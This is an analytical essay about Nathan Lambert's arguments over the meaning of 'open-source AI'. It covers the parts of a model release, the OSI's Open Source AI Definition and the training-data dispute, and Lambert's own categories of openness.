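# Nathan Lambert on what counts as open-source AI

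## What "open source" meant for software, and why AI models strain it

"Open-source AI" is the usual name for AI models that their developers publish for anyone to download, unlike models such as Claude, which customers can reach only through the developer's own servers. The name comes from software, where a non-profit has maintained a written definition of "open source" for more than 25 years. Companies use the term much more loosely for AI models, applying it to releases that differ in what they contain and what their licences permit. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued since 2024 that the label hides these differences. He asks what a company has given away when it publishes a model and calls it open source.

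### The parts of a release

To build a language model, a developer gathers a very large body of text, the training data. A program called the training code then adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts that text well. Another, much smaller program, the inference code, loads the weights and computes an answer to a user's question. A company can publish any of these parts and keep the rest private.

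Weights and inference code are enough to run a model on one's own machines. In Latent Space's *Llama 2* (2023), the hosts of the podcast for AI engineers said this appeals commercially because many businesses, hospitals, government bodies and armed forces cannot send sensitive data to an outside provider. Lambert makes a similar point about secure government networks with no outside connection, where someone can bring in a model on a thumb drive. Weights also allow fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. This takes far less text and computing than training a model from scratch.

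Training code shows outsiders how the developer made a model and lets them repeat the procedure on their own text, but they would need the original text to make the same model. Irene Solaiman, a colleague of Lambert's at the AI company Hugging Face, sorted the components of a release by whether they help people access the model, analyze its risks, or replicate it. Training data serves the last two purposes, as Lambert noted in the Interconnects post *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open* (2023), since people need it to look for copyrighted material or social bias and to rebuild a model.

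Suppose a model correctly answers a hard question from a published mathematics exam. It may have worked the answer out, or the question and its solution may have been in the training data, in which case the score is weak evidence of ability. Somebody who has only the weights can reword the question or change the numbers and see whether the answers get worse, but at best this gives them grounds for suspicion. The training code hardly helps unless it includes a step that filters out known test questions. Somebody with the training data can search it for the question, though the search might miss a paraphrase or a translation.

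The Latent Space panel ran into this kind of problem with Llama 2, which Meta had released that week. The model had done rather badly on a standard programming test, but Matt Bornstein, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought it reasoned well enough to suggest that Meta had trained it on more code than the result implied. Another speaker replied that this was hard to know because Meta did not say. The software developer Simon Willison complained that users need to know such things before they can decide what to use a model for.

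Meta had been more forthcoming five months earlier. Its paper on the first LLaMA described the training data in enough detail for an outside project, RedPajama, to rebuild the dataset, and other groups trained new models on the copy. The same paper disclosed that the data included Books3, a collection of about 190,000 pirated e-books, and by July the comedian Sarah Silverman was suing Meta. Willison wondered whether the lawsuit explained Meta's silence about its data the second time. Comparing the two papers shows how useful a description of the data is to outsiders, who rebuilt the first dataset but had to guess how much of the second was code.

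### Free software and open source

Programmers argued over a similar question decades earlier and arrived at two answers. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture Lambert gave at Harvard in October 2026, presents one as ethical and the other as pragmatic.

The ethical stance belongs to the Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985. Its *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute their changed versions. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so a free program may cost money. Users need a program's source code to change it and distribute their changed versions. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a compiler translates into instructions for the machine.

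Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in February 1998, and its first board decided to concentrate on explaining and protecting the label "open source". The argument for open source was that openness is a better way to build software. The OSI's test is a list of ten criteria, which it derived from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Most of the criteria set rules for licences, which may not require a royalty for redistribution, for instance, and must allow modified versions.

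Two of these criteria matter most for AI models. A licence must not discriminate against any person or group, and it must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives business and genetic research as examples of fields that a licence may not exclude. The OSI says the first rule is meant to allow as many different contributors as possible, and the second to prevent licences that shut out commercial users. A licence is therefore not open source if it excludes a company's rivals, or if it excludes arms manufacturers on pacifist grounds. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its response to Llama 2, the OSI added that nobody can know beforehand where a program will be useful. The Linux kernel, for example, has ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets.

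Lambert thinks the definition of open source would look very different if it were first drafted today. For the Interconnects post *The koan of an open-source LLM* (March 2024), he talked to people who were there when the definition took shape in the 1990s, among them Brian Behlendorf and Mitchell Baker, and they remembered ideological battles over single words. The internet was still a niche subject then, while AI today is a household term and a political issue. This is speculation, though AI developers do write lists of forbidden uses into their licences, which the 1990s definition ruled out.

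### What counts as the source of a model

The definition also requires the source code, which it specifies as the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. The Free Software Foundation uses nearly the same test. The test is easy to apply to ordinary software, because programmers edit the text they wrote and run the compiler again, and hardly anyone would choose to edit the machine instructions.

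Nobody writes a model's weights, and nobody can read them as one reads a program, so it is unclear which part of a model is its source. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Open source AI isn't open source* argued that the data is the code and the model is merely what the code compiles to. Another replied that a programmer would not prefer to modify the data. Hardly anyone would start from a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and pay around $200,000 to "compile" a model that somebody else has already compiled and given away, rather than start from the finished weights.

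Each commenter is right about a different kind of change. To make a model answer in a company's house style, an engineer fine-tunes the weights and doesn't need the original data. To remove a pirated book from the model's training, the engineer needs the data, the training code and the money for another run. The preferred form for modifying a model therefore depends on the purpose, a difficulty that did not arise in defining open-source software.

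AI models also take far more computing to reproduce than software does. A programmer can often recompile a program on a laptop, whereas training Llama 2 took about three million hours of processor time, according to one of the Latent Space speakers. Lambert conceded in 2023 that the public would very rarely be able to reproduce a model in full, and that any classification should allow for this.

He nevertheless thought the missing data counted against Llama 2 more than its licence did. If the company that maintains an open-source program loses interest, others can carry on from the source code. Users of Llama 2 could go on fine-tuning the weights they had, but nobody outside Meta could repeat the training that produced them, and Lambert expected a serious setback for everyone building on the model if Meta ever stopped. Publishing the data would have solved only part of the problem, because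 few organisations could have paid for the computing, though the groups that trained models on the rebuilt LLaMA dataset had shown that some could.

The rules on persons and fields of use apply to models without any such trouble, because they concern who may use a thing and for what, whether that thing is a program or a file of numbers. The OSI could therefore reject Llama 2's licence in 2023, before anyone had agreed on what the source of a model is. At the time, it openly doubted whether the term "open source" could apply to a model made of "several resources of different kinds", and it later wrote a separate definition for AI systems.

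### Lambert and the naming of Llama 2

Lambert came to the subject through his own mistake. He joined Hugging Face, whose website hosts published models, in May 2022 after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. After the release of ChatGPT he wrote a widely read explanation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and the company formed a team around the topic. Hugging Face worked with Meta on the release of Llama 2, and Lambert read the paper in advance. When Meta released the model on 18 July 2023, it described Llama 2 as open source, and Lambert repeated the description. The next day he corrected the title of the Interconnects post *Llama 2* and added that the model was technically not open source. In March 2024 he recalled that he had copied Meta's messaging and that Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had rightly called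 him out. EleutherAI is a research group that publishes its models with their training data and code.

Within days he wrote a longer account of how informed people come to make this error. He wrote that closed laboratories were pulling ahead, and that advocates of openness felt they were losing and were tempted to count every downloadable model as a victory. He held that Meta had not released Llama 2 as a fully open-source model, but that the release was still the biggest event of the year in open-source AI. He gave himself roughly a B for his own care with the term.

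His standard has become stricter since. In July 2023 he still thought it might be useful to call a model open source if its weights were fully available and free of restrictions. By March 2024 he took the term to mean that every part was accessible, and in the Harvard lecture he defines open source as weights plus training data and code.

Alessio Fanelli, one of the Latent Space hosts, argued in *LLaMA2 isn't "Open Source"* (2023) that most AI engineers already took the term to mean only downloadable weights, and that this did not matter. Lambert quoted the piece with approval but thought it did matter, because in his view the difference was not nearly clear enough to policymakers. Engineers can read a licence and see which files are missing, but policymakers mostly go by the name. Fanelli was right about usage, which has not changed much in the three years since. Mozilla's *The State of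 Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of the training data that the OSI's definition for AI requires.

Lambert is not a neutral party, because he has worked on open models himself. At the conference where he was writing about Llama 2, he met Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and learned that Ai2 was hiring. He started there in October 2023, as he recounts in the Interconnects post *Farewell Ai2*, and became the post-training lead for the institute's Olmo models, which Ai2 releases with weights, data and code. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026 and now runs Trillium Labs, which he calls his "new post-training non-profit" in *My recent talks on the state of post-training &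 open models* (Lambert, 2026).

For most of the time Lambert has written about definitions, his employer, Ai2, paid him to build the kind of model that his scheme ranks as most open. When he sorted models into three categories in March 2024, he put Ai2's OLMo in the most open one. "I'm biased", he said of OLMo in a passage that Willison quoted in May 2025. He discloses on Interconnects that since June 2026 he has also been a paid adviser to Mercor and to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models.

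This interest is real but does not explain his view. He stopped calling Llama 2 open source while still at Hugging Face, which was trying to make money from the commercial use of such models and had little to gain from a stricter definition. His best-known work also relies on the less open kind of release. Tülu 3, a 2024 project he initiated at Ai2, applied the institute's post-training to a Llama 3 base model. The Harvard lecture lists Llama 3 under open weights and Tülu 3 under "fully open", but by the lecture's own definition, only the training Ai2 added is fully open.

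## Lambert's categories of openness and how they were received

By early 2024 people commonly called any language model with downloadable weights an "open LLM". Lambert had tried to make the term work for about six months but found that it covered two different kinds of release. Meta and Mistral published weights with little information about how they had made them, mainly so that others could build products. Ai2 and EleutherAI published as much as they could, so that scientists could study how the models work. In March he proposed separate names for the two in the koan post on Interconnects.

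### Two questions and three categories

The proposal replaces the single question of whether a model is open or closed with two: whether the developer published the weights of the base model, and whether it also published the data and code behind them. A developer who has published the whole training process has published the weights too, so the answers yield three categories:

- *Openly trained models* come with data, training code and weights, "without usage restrictions". Lambert's examples were OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia.
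- *Permissible usage models* come with base weights and inference code, which makes them easy to fine-tune and pass on. His examples were Llama, Mistral's models and Google's Gemma.
- *Closed models* are all the rest, from GPT-4 to fine-tuned weights that somebody has uploaded without much information.

He did not expect this to be the final version, but he thought it showed what kind of classification would help policymakers.

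The middle category takes no account of most licence terms. Lambert suggested marking these separately with short codes like those of Creative Commons, whose standard licences let authors share work on terms they choose. For example, anyone may reuse a photograph marked CC BY-NC for noncommercial purposes if they credit the photographer. AI developers could agree on base terms and add codes for their restrictions, such as N.O. for no training on the model's outputs, or N.W. for no "waifus", the fictional girlfriends that some users have chatbots play. Llama 2's licence forbids using its output to improve other language models, so Llama 2 would be a permissible usage model with N.O. attached, while a Mistral model under the Apache licence would have no code.

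Luis Villa, a lawyer at the software company Tidelift, raised a similar worry that month in MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means*. He warned that a growing number of incompatible "open-ish" licences would make it harder for small developers to build on each other's work. Standard codes might have helped, but companies kept drafting their own terms. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reported that custom licences were becoming more popular and that about half of the models examined had no licence.

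The koan of the title, a paradoxical Zen riddle, is about who gets to decide what counts as open source. Lambert thought that people would be slow to adopt a definition that didn't suit Meta, or wouldn't adopt it at all, but that one written to suit Meta would hardly separate Llama from OLMo. Advocates of openness also couldn't simply ignore the company, because the open ecosystem might not be financially possible in its current form without rich organisations giving models away.

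The problem is easier to solve if the definition is meant for regulators. According to MIT Technology Review's article, the EU's then-new AI Act exempts certain open-source projects from some of its stricter requirements. Legislators can write a definition into such an exemption without Meta's agreement, though Meta may lobby them. Lambert's view moved in this direction. In his August 2024 Interconnects post *On the current definition of open-source AI*, he wrote that Llama would stay popular with developers whether or not it was technically open source, and that a definition would mostly serve regulation and good practice.

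### Three words and four motives

A few weeks after the koan post, Lambert published *We disagree on what open-source AI should mean* on Interconnects. Leading advocates had by then largely replaced "open source" with "openness", which is no more specific about what a release contains. Lambert split openness into three parts, using terms he credits to William Isaac of DeepMind. Disclosure is the detail a developer gives about a model. Accessibility covers the interfaces and infrastructure people need to use it. Availability is distribution, which a developer can limit by vetting people before they download anything.

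Lambert thought the mix of categories would show what an organisation wanted. Companies that use openness for public relations put availability first, since uploading a file takes little effort and gets news coverage.

The same post sorts supporters of open models into four groups. The first is techno-optimists and capitalists, who want AI soon and expect to profit from it. Lambert called Mark Zuckerberg their reasonable face because he had told investors plainly how open models serve Meta's business. The second is scientists, among whom Lambert counts himself and Ai2, who want the public to understand the technology. The third cares about inclusion and fears the concentration of power, and can point to work that open models have made possible in less widely spoken languages. The fourth is freedom advocates, including veterans of the 1990s who told Lambert at a conference that his generation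 was neglecting the argument for owning one's own technology. Lambert presented almost the same four motives in his Harvard lecture of October 2026.

These groups need different things from a release. A start-up can do without the training data if the weights are good and the licence lets it sell a product. A scientist might put up with a ban on commercial use but needs the data. A freedom advocate objects to any list of forbidden uses, even if the release is complete. So the groups disagree about the definition, and Lambert thought this was fine.

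MIT Technology Review thought the lack of an agreed definition was a problem, because powerful companies could define the term to suit themselves. Lambert answered that open-source projects involve many people by design, so nobody should be surprised by long arguments. He recalled working at Hugging Face on TRL, a code library for reinforcement learning from human feedback, when a rival library called TRLX seemed well ahead. Thom Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, reassured him that open source thrives when several groups work on the same thing. TRL ultimately stayed in use longer.

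The story is a poor guide to definitions. Two libraries can coexist because each programmer picks one, but a law that exempts open-source models has to specify which models it means. Villa expected industry to supply a definition if the community did not settle on one quickly, and said that Zuckerberg "has a very big megaphone". By August, Lambert himself was calling for "a strong and early definition", which he hoped would protect open developers from legal pressure over their data.

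### Five releases sorted both ways

Lambert placed only some of these models himself. The other entries follow from his descriptions.

| Release | Category | Disclosure | Accessibility | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Ai2) | Openly trained | High | High; runs on consumer hardware | High for the weights; at first a form for the data |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Permissible usage | Low on data | High | High, on Meta's terms |
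| Mistral's Apache models | Permissible usage | Low on data | High | High |
| Grok (xAI) | Permissible usage | Very low | Low; 314 billion weights | High |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Permissible usage | High, with some data missing | Depends on the model's size | High |

Four of the five fall in the same category. Nvidia publishes a good part of Nemotron's training data, including datasets of human feedback, reasoning examples and code examples that Lambert listed alongside an interview on Interconnects. Elon Musk's company xAI published Grok with no real documentation. The three words distinguish these two models because Nemotron scores high on disclosure, while Grok scores only on availability.

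Neither the three words nor the three categories separate Llama 2 from Mistral's models, although Lambert called the difference between their licences "astronomical". The three words don't obviously cover licences, since a company can let everybody download a model and still forbid them to compete with it. The three categories mention usage restrictions only to exclude models from the top category. The 2024 scheme would also treat two of Meta's 2026 releases alike, although Constellation Research reported in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* that Muse Glimmer came under Apache 2.0, while the open version of Muse Spark has a restriction based on revenue.

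OLMo did not meet Lambert's test for the top category when he used it as an example. When Ai2 released it in February 2024, Willison noted that the model and code were under Apache 2.0 but the training data was under Ai2's own ImpACT licence. The data was Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens. According to Ai2's *Dolma* page, people got access automatically after giving their name, affiliation and intended use. Ai2 classed Dolma as medium risk, and its terms for that class prohibited redistributing the dataset. The terms also required anyone who published a model trained on Dolma to pass Ai2's use restrictions on to their users and fill in a short public report.

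Lambert asked in the koan post whether a model with a gated dataset still counts as openly trained. He did not answer, and he did not mention that Dolma, the dataset from his employer, Ai2, was gated. On 15 April, Ai2 moved Dolma to a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it with attribution. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had found uses for the data that needed more flexible terms. If Lambert's categories were strictly applied, OLMo would have been in the same category as Llama 2 until that day and then moved to a more open one, although Ai2 had released nothing new.

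### Separating the parts from the terms

Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the OSI, saw the difficulty with Llama. After hearing from him, Lambert added a note to the koan post saying that Llama's licence was "squarely at odds" with open-source principles and that the scheme needed more variations. He also wrote that companies ought to say when some releases are not open source, but would lose publicity by doing so.

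A more thorough fix came out of the conference where Lambert had met the veterans, which Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in February 2024 for more than 40 people. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) was published that May, with both Lambert and Maffulli among its sixteen authors. It separates the components of an AI system, such as datasets, code and weights, from the attributes of each component, which are its documentation, safeguards and licence. The paper calls this distinction crucial and says that some frameworks overlook it. It doesn't name them, but Lambert's categories from two months earlier fit the description.

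The Columbia paper deliberately leaves open source undefined. It reviews about a dozen earlier schemes and projects, but not Lambert's categories. Few if any later papers or policy documents seem to cite the categories either. *When Openness Fails* (2025), for instance, refers to the Columbia paper instead, so Lambert has probably influenced the academic debate more through that joint work than through his own categories.

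Solaiman had published a finer scale in 2023, with six levels of access. Basdevant and colleagues list the levels, in order, as fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (a connection to the developer's servers), downloadable and fully open. The scale separates several kinds of release that Lambert calls closed. But Llama 2 and Mistral's models both count as downloadable, so a longer scale does not solve the problem if it measures only access.

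The Model Openness Framework, which a group at the Linux Foundation published in the same month as the koan post, does solve it. It ranks releases in three classes by how complete they are: Class III has what people need to use the model, Class II adds tools, and Class I adds everything else, including the data. A component counts only if it has an open licence. Slides from SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre, describe this as a yes-or-no matter: people must be free to use, modify and share the component. Llama 2 therefore does not qualify for any class, while a Mistral model can qualify for Class III if it includes the other required components. Dolma's first licence would have kept OLMo out of Class I, but not out of every class.

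*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) goes into still more detail, grading the code and data at each stage of a model's development by licence. OpenAI's GPT-2 gets the highest grade for its weights and the lowest for its training data. Separate grades like these are informative but awkward to put in a sentence or write into law.

Lambert also distrusted detailed scoring because he thought developers would game it. He and people at EleutherAI had predicted this of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators. He felt the prediction was confirmed in February 2024, when CroissantLLM's developers advertised the small French-English model's score. A scheme with three categories gives developers less to game, but it has to use the right criteria.

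### The words that stuck

Some participants in the OSI's process wanted to recognise more than one degree of openness. A volunteer who writes as "zack" on the Linux news site LWN described the attempt in a comment, *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it* (2024). Once it was clear that the OSI would not require access to training data, zack pushed for two official terms, such as "open weight" and "open source". The alternative was a number from one to four, depending on whether the data was open, public, obtainable or private. Both proposals failed, but zack still thought the resulting definition was better than nothing.

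The two terms spread anyway. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells researchers to distinguish open-weight models from models that meet the OSI's definition of open source. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own machine, found both purists who defend the term "open source" and pragmatists who mostly care about what a release lets them do.

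Lambert soon dropped his own names for the categories. By August 2024 he was contrasting "truly open source" models with "open-weight models with special licenses". In Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, from July 2025, he contrasted "open weights" with a "fully open" model, which comes with data, training code, logs and an account of the developers' decisions. He renamed the project a month later, as Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* records. "Fully open" and "truly open" are terms of praise and tell a newcomer less than "openly trained", which described how a developer made the model.

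Lambert uses "open source" more loosely when he writes for the general public. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed that several media outlets turned down, Lambert and Xu (2026) describe open source as "simply a process" for sharing and building technology publicly and transparently, then refer to "Open source AI, mostly in the form of open weight models". Most of what they defend is not open source by the definition Lambert gave at Harvard four months later.

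Using the term loosely weakens the op-ed's argument about safety, though the choice can be defended because lay readers know the term and a ban on publishing weights would also affect fully open models. Lambert and Xu argue that open source is inherently transparent, and that this makes models safer because more engineers can remove unwanted behaviour such as censorship. But Lambert had earlier written in *The American DeepSeek Project* that nobody would ever be able to prove that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, do not leave vulnerabilities in code, and that fine-tuning cannot fix many such problems. By that account, open-weight models largely lack the transparency that the op-ed attributes to them.

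In the Harvard lecture, Lambert sorts models by their parts into "open weights" and "open source" and treats licences on a separate slide, which removes the main fault of the 2024 categories. Citing Solaiman, he also places the two terms on a spectrum and gives Nemotron as the prime example of a model in between. He applies "open source" to licences as well, saying that custom ones do not qualify, so the term still has two meanings in the lecture. A Mistral model under Apache 2.0 therefore has an open-source licence but is not an open-source model. Three weeks later, on his podcast *Interconnects*, Lambert titled an episode about Nvidia's support for open models "Open-source AI without Jensen".

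## Training data and the Open Source Initiative's definition

In 2022 the OSI began working out what counts as the source of a model, and on 28 October 2024 it released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). The definition keeps the four freedoms of free software and the idea that people need the form of a system best suited to making changes. The main dispute was over whether that form includes the training data. Lambert thought a good description of the data could be enough, even though his own employer published its training data.

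### What a developer must release

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires weights, code and "data information". The weights must come under terms the OSI approves. The code must be complete, including the training settings and the programs that processed and filtered the data. Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". A company that calls only its weights open source must still meet these requirements, because "open-source weights" must come with the code and data information used to produce them.

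The Open Source Initiative decided early in the drafting process not to require the training data itself. According to its report on how it drafted the definition, volunteers looked at four systems in early 2024, including Llama 2 and Pythia, and voted on which components people need to exercise the four freedoms. The votes put weights and training code in the "required" category and training datasets in "maybe required". The OSI set the cutoff for required components just above datasets, a choice it describes as arbitrary, and then checked whether this sorted known models sensibly. It wanted to include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, but exclude Llama, Grok and Microsoft's Phi. Pythia, OLMo and three others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

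So a definition can exclude Llama without requiring its training data, largely by requiring training code, which companies rarely publish. But the check provides little evidence about whether people can properly study or modify a model without its data.

### How the data rule changed

Lambert wrote about draft 0.0.9, which the OSI released in August 2024. It required enough information about the training data for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 drops the quoted phrase and sets stricter requirements for the information. The developer must completely describe all the training data, including data that can't be shared, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say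 where to get it.

The OSI's reasoning changed more than the wording. In August, its *Community input drives the new draft of the Open Source AI Definition* called training data "a benefit, not a requirement", on the grounds that the model had already learned what was in it. By October, the OSI admitted in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments* that it had failed to make a basic rule clear: "if you can share the data you must." Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* applies this rule to four classes of data. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find data that is merely public, or that others can obtain or buy. They must describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records.

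The definition doesn't include the rule about sharing, though. If a company trains a model on its own unpublished manuals, which it has the right to publish, the FAQ would require it to release them, but the text of version 1.0 requires only a description. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) doesn't resolve this difference. It says that open-source AI comes with either the training data or "a detailed account of how the data was built", which suggests that developers can choose between them.

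### Lambert's case for the compromise

In his August post on Interconnects, Lambert placed the draft between two camps. One wants every detail needed to reproduce a model, and the other calls a model open source if people can download it and use it easily. The AI Alliance, an industry group, is close to the second camp. It lists Llama alongside OLMo and treats published datasets as helpful but not strictly required.

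Lambert's argument for the middle position starts with the law. Much of the text in a training set is copyrighted, and some of it is personal data, which he thought developers should not share as freely as source code. Publishing either can get a developer into legal trouble even where training on it is lawful. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum discussion of the draft gave the example of Japan, where developers can generally copy published works for training without permission but may not distribute the resulting dataset to the public.

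Ai2 had this problem itself. Lambert wrote that only some of Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, was entirely clear of such questions. He also asked what happens to an "open source" dataset if its publisher later removes personal data to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets a different version from the one the model was trained on. The publisher could make the two match again only by putting the personal data back.

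He also argued that datasets decay even when nobody objects to them. Links break, websites take down their collections, and lawsuits get in the way. Programmers write code for a purpose and distribute it themselves, whereas AI developers mostly gather data that other people made for other reasons. He therefore concluded that a workable definition "cannot require parties to commit potentially illegal acts with data", though others must still be able to build on the system. A developer could publish the data or document it well enough, but would have to release the training code and settings either way.

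This also reflected a worry about fairness. Open developers disclose the data they use, so they face the criticism and legal risk for practices that closed companies share. Closed companies can also afford to build their own web crawlers when public archives come under pressure.

The legal argument against requiring all training texts to be freely redistributable is strong. OLMo would fail that requirement, by Lambert's own account of Dolma. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended version 1.0 on similar grounds in the Open Source Initiative (2024) launch announcement, warning that a pristine standard no developer meets could backfire.

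But a definition doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything. A developer who cannot lawfully share data could release the model under a name other than "open source". Lambert's premise is stronger if a law attaches benefits to that name, because a strict definition would then reward developers for taking legal risks with other people's text. Data decay is a good reason not to strip a model of its status when part of its data disappears, but it is also a reason to prefer archived copies to lists of links, which decay faster.

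### The case for requiring the data

The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is the source code of a neural network, because it is how the model gets programmed. He therefore thought it made no sense for the OSI's definition to allow secret data, and he suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the open-source label had co-opted the OSI. He also wrongly said that the definition allows secret mechanisms; the definition requires the complete training code. Maffulli of the OSI replied in the comments that companies like Meta were fighting the definition.

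A commenter in the forum discussion of draft 0.0.9 illustrated the argument about source code with PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. If every compiled copy of PostgreSQL vanished, programmers could rebuild it from the source, but if a model's weights vanished and its developer had kept the data private, nobody else could rebuild them. The commenter compared fine-tuning to adding a separate package to a program, which is useful but does not change the program's source. If a supposedly open-source program needed proprietary code, the OSI would not accept it, however good the reasons for keeping that code closed.

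In its FAQ, the OSI replies that people write the Linux kernel and can reliably rebuild it, while a model acquires its behaviour in training that even its creators struggle to repeat. This is a fair answer to critics who want to recreate a model exactly, but not to Barker (2024), who wanted to know how a model would differ if its developer had left out some of the data. To find out, a researcher retrains the model without that data and compares the two versions. If the rest of the data also differs from the original, the researcher cannot tell which change made the difference. Barker reported that most speakers in a discussion at OggCamp, a British open-source event, agreed with him. One objected that training data is like a programmer's private notes, which no open-source project has to publish. But training data is used to produce the model, whereas those notes are not used to compile the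 program.

Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce the rule. A participant in the same forum thread asked what counts as "equivalent" and how much difference "substantially" allows, and warned that developers could use synthetic data to hide their true sources. Version 1.0 addresses part of this by requiring developers to disclose the provenance of all the data, but it keeps the phrase "substantially equivalent." An outsider who has only a description of the data also cannot check whether that description is complete.

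Lambert's reasons are enough to reject the demand that every developer publish everything. He didn't show, or claim, that a description of the data is as good as the data itself for studying a model. The draft he defended also let developers withhold data they could lawfully publish, and his reasons don't justify that. One critic in the draft's forum thread proposed requiring open data at first and relaxing the rule later, because it would be awkward to tighten the rule later and tell developers that their models were no longer open source.

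Schneier accepted that hospitals cannot publish patient records and suggested calling models trained on them "open weights" instead. But a model from a hospital that released all its code and a full description of its records would then have the same label as Llama, for which Meta releases neither, whereas the OSI's rule distinguishes between the two.

The best evidence for the critics is the OSI's own September 2026 article. It illustrates the value of open-source AI with a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. They used the full dataset and intermediate versions of the model. If Ai2 had published only a description of its data, Olmo could still have met the OSI's definition, but the researchers could not have done the study in that way.

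### Lambert's stricter standard

Neither Lambert nor Ai2 was listed among the endorsers of version 1.0 at its launch. The list did include EleutherAI and Percy Liang of Stanford, whom Lambert had thanked for conversations that informed the August post. Two days after the launch, in *Why I build open language models* on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that current efforts to define open-source AI "have too much agreement". He was comparing them with the even more contentious 1990s. Without that comparison the complaint would be odd, because Schneier and others were about to attack the definition. Lambert also wanted a definition that works without Meta, which might stop releasing models at any time.

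Lambert continued to use a stricter standard for his own work. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2025, he said that the community did not fully agree on the term, but that for Ai2 "truly open source" meant releasing the training data, the training code and the weights. In August 2025, after OpenAI released open-weight models, his colleague Hanna Hajishirzi told GeekWire that the debate over "meaningful openness" was unresolved. She also wanted open data and intermediate checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training.

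The definition Lambert gave in his Harvard lecture requires the training data and makes no exception for data that a developer cannot share. A model trained on a hospital's private records could therefore be open source for the OSI but only open-weight for Lambert. He had already hinted at this difference in an August 2024 post, where he reserved "truly open source" for the models of a few small players but accepted the OSI's draft definition as a public standard. The two positions are compatible if the OSI's definition is a legal minimum and Lambert's describes what scientists need. Using the same name for both is still awkward, because much of his writing criticizes labels that hide differences.

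### Tülu 3 and models that learn from other models

Lambert thought people should test the definition on difficult cases, and suggested some himself. In one, a developer takes a model that is not open source and fine-tunes it on open data. Lambert read the draft to mean that the resulting model would not count as open source, and called this reasonable. The OSI had said in August that every component of a larger system must meet the standard.

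Three months later Ai2 released Tülu 3, which fits the case exactly, because Ai2 published its post-training data and code but started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry says nothing is known about the base model's pre-training data, and lists the finished model under the Llama 3.1 licence. Tülu 3 therefore fails on data information and terms, and it also lacks Meta's code for training the base model.

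On its Tülu 3 page, Ai2 promises "fully open-source data, code, and recipes", which is accurate because it refers only to Ai2's contribution. Interconnects' *(Voiceover) Tülu 3* (2024) similarly offers "open-source, frontier-model post-training". Ai2 was less careful when, according to VentureBeat, it said that Tülu 3 and its other models were fully open source. Even on the OSI's own forum, the post *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model* said that the largest version seemed to adhere to the OSAID. It quoted Hajishirzi as saying that Ai2 used no closed datasets, which can only be true of the training Ai2 did itself.

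Lambert therefore contradicted the rule he endorsed in 2024 when he listed Tülu as open source in the Harvard lecture. Applying the same recipe to an OLMo base model would avoid this problem.

Lambert's other case, distillation, might still be a problem for it. In distillation, a smaller model learns to match the probability that a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible next word. Lambert wrote that even if Google published all the pre-training text for its Gemma model, Gemma should not count as open source unless Google also released the teacher. Version 1.0 doesn't mention teachers but points to a similar answer, because somebody with the text and the code, but without the teacher or its recorded probabilities, could not repeat the training.

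The answer is less clear when the teacher supplies only written text. Ai2, for instance, used OpenAI's closed GPT-4o to write some of the examples in Tülu 3's post-training data. Ai2 published them, so anyone can train on them without access to GPT-4o. But outsiders cannot find out what GPT-4o itself was trained on, so they don't know the data's full provenance. Neither Lambert's verdict on Gemma nor the definition settles the question, since the definition requires provenance but doesn't specify how far back it must go. Developers now use a lot of synthetic data, so a strict answer would disqualify many models that otherwise look fully open.

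### Whether the definition helps regulators

Lambert seems to have been right that the definition would matter little to the market, judging by Mozilla's survey of notable releases. His example for regulation was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He hoped that future versions of such a bill could exempt or protect systems certified as open source.

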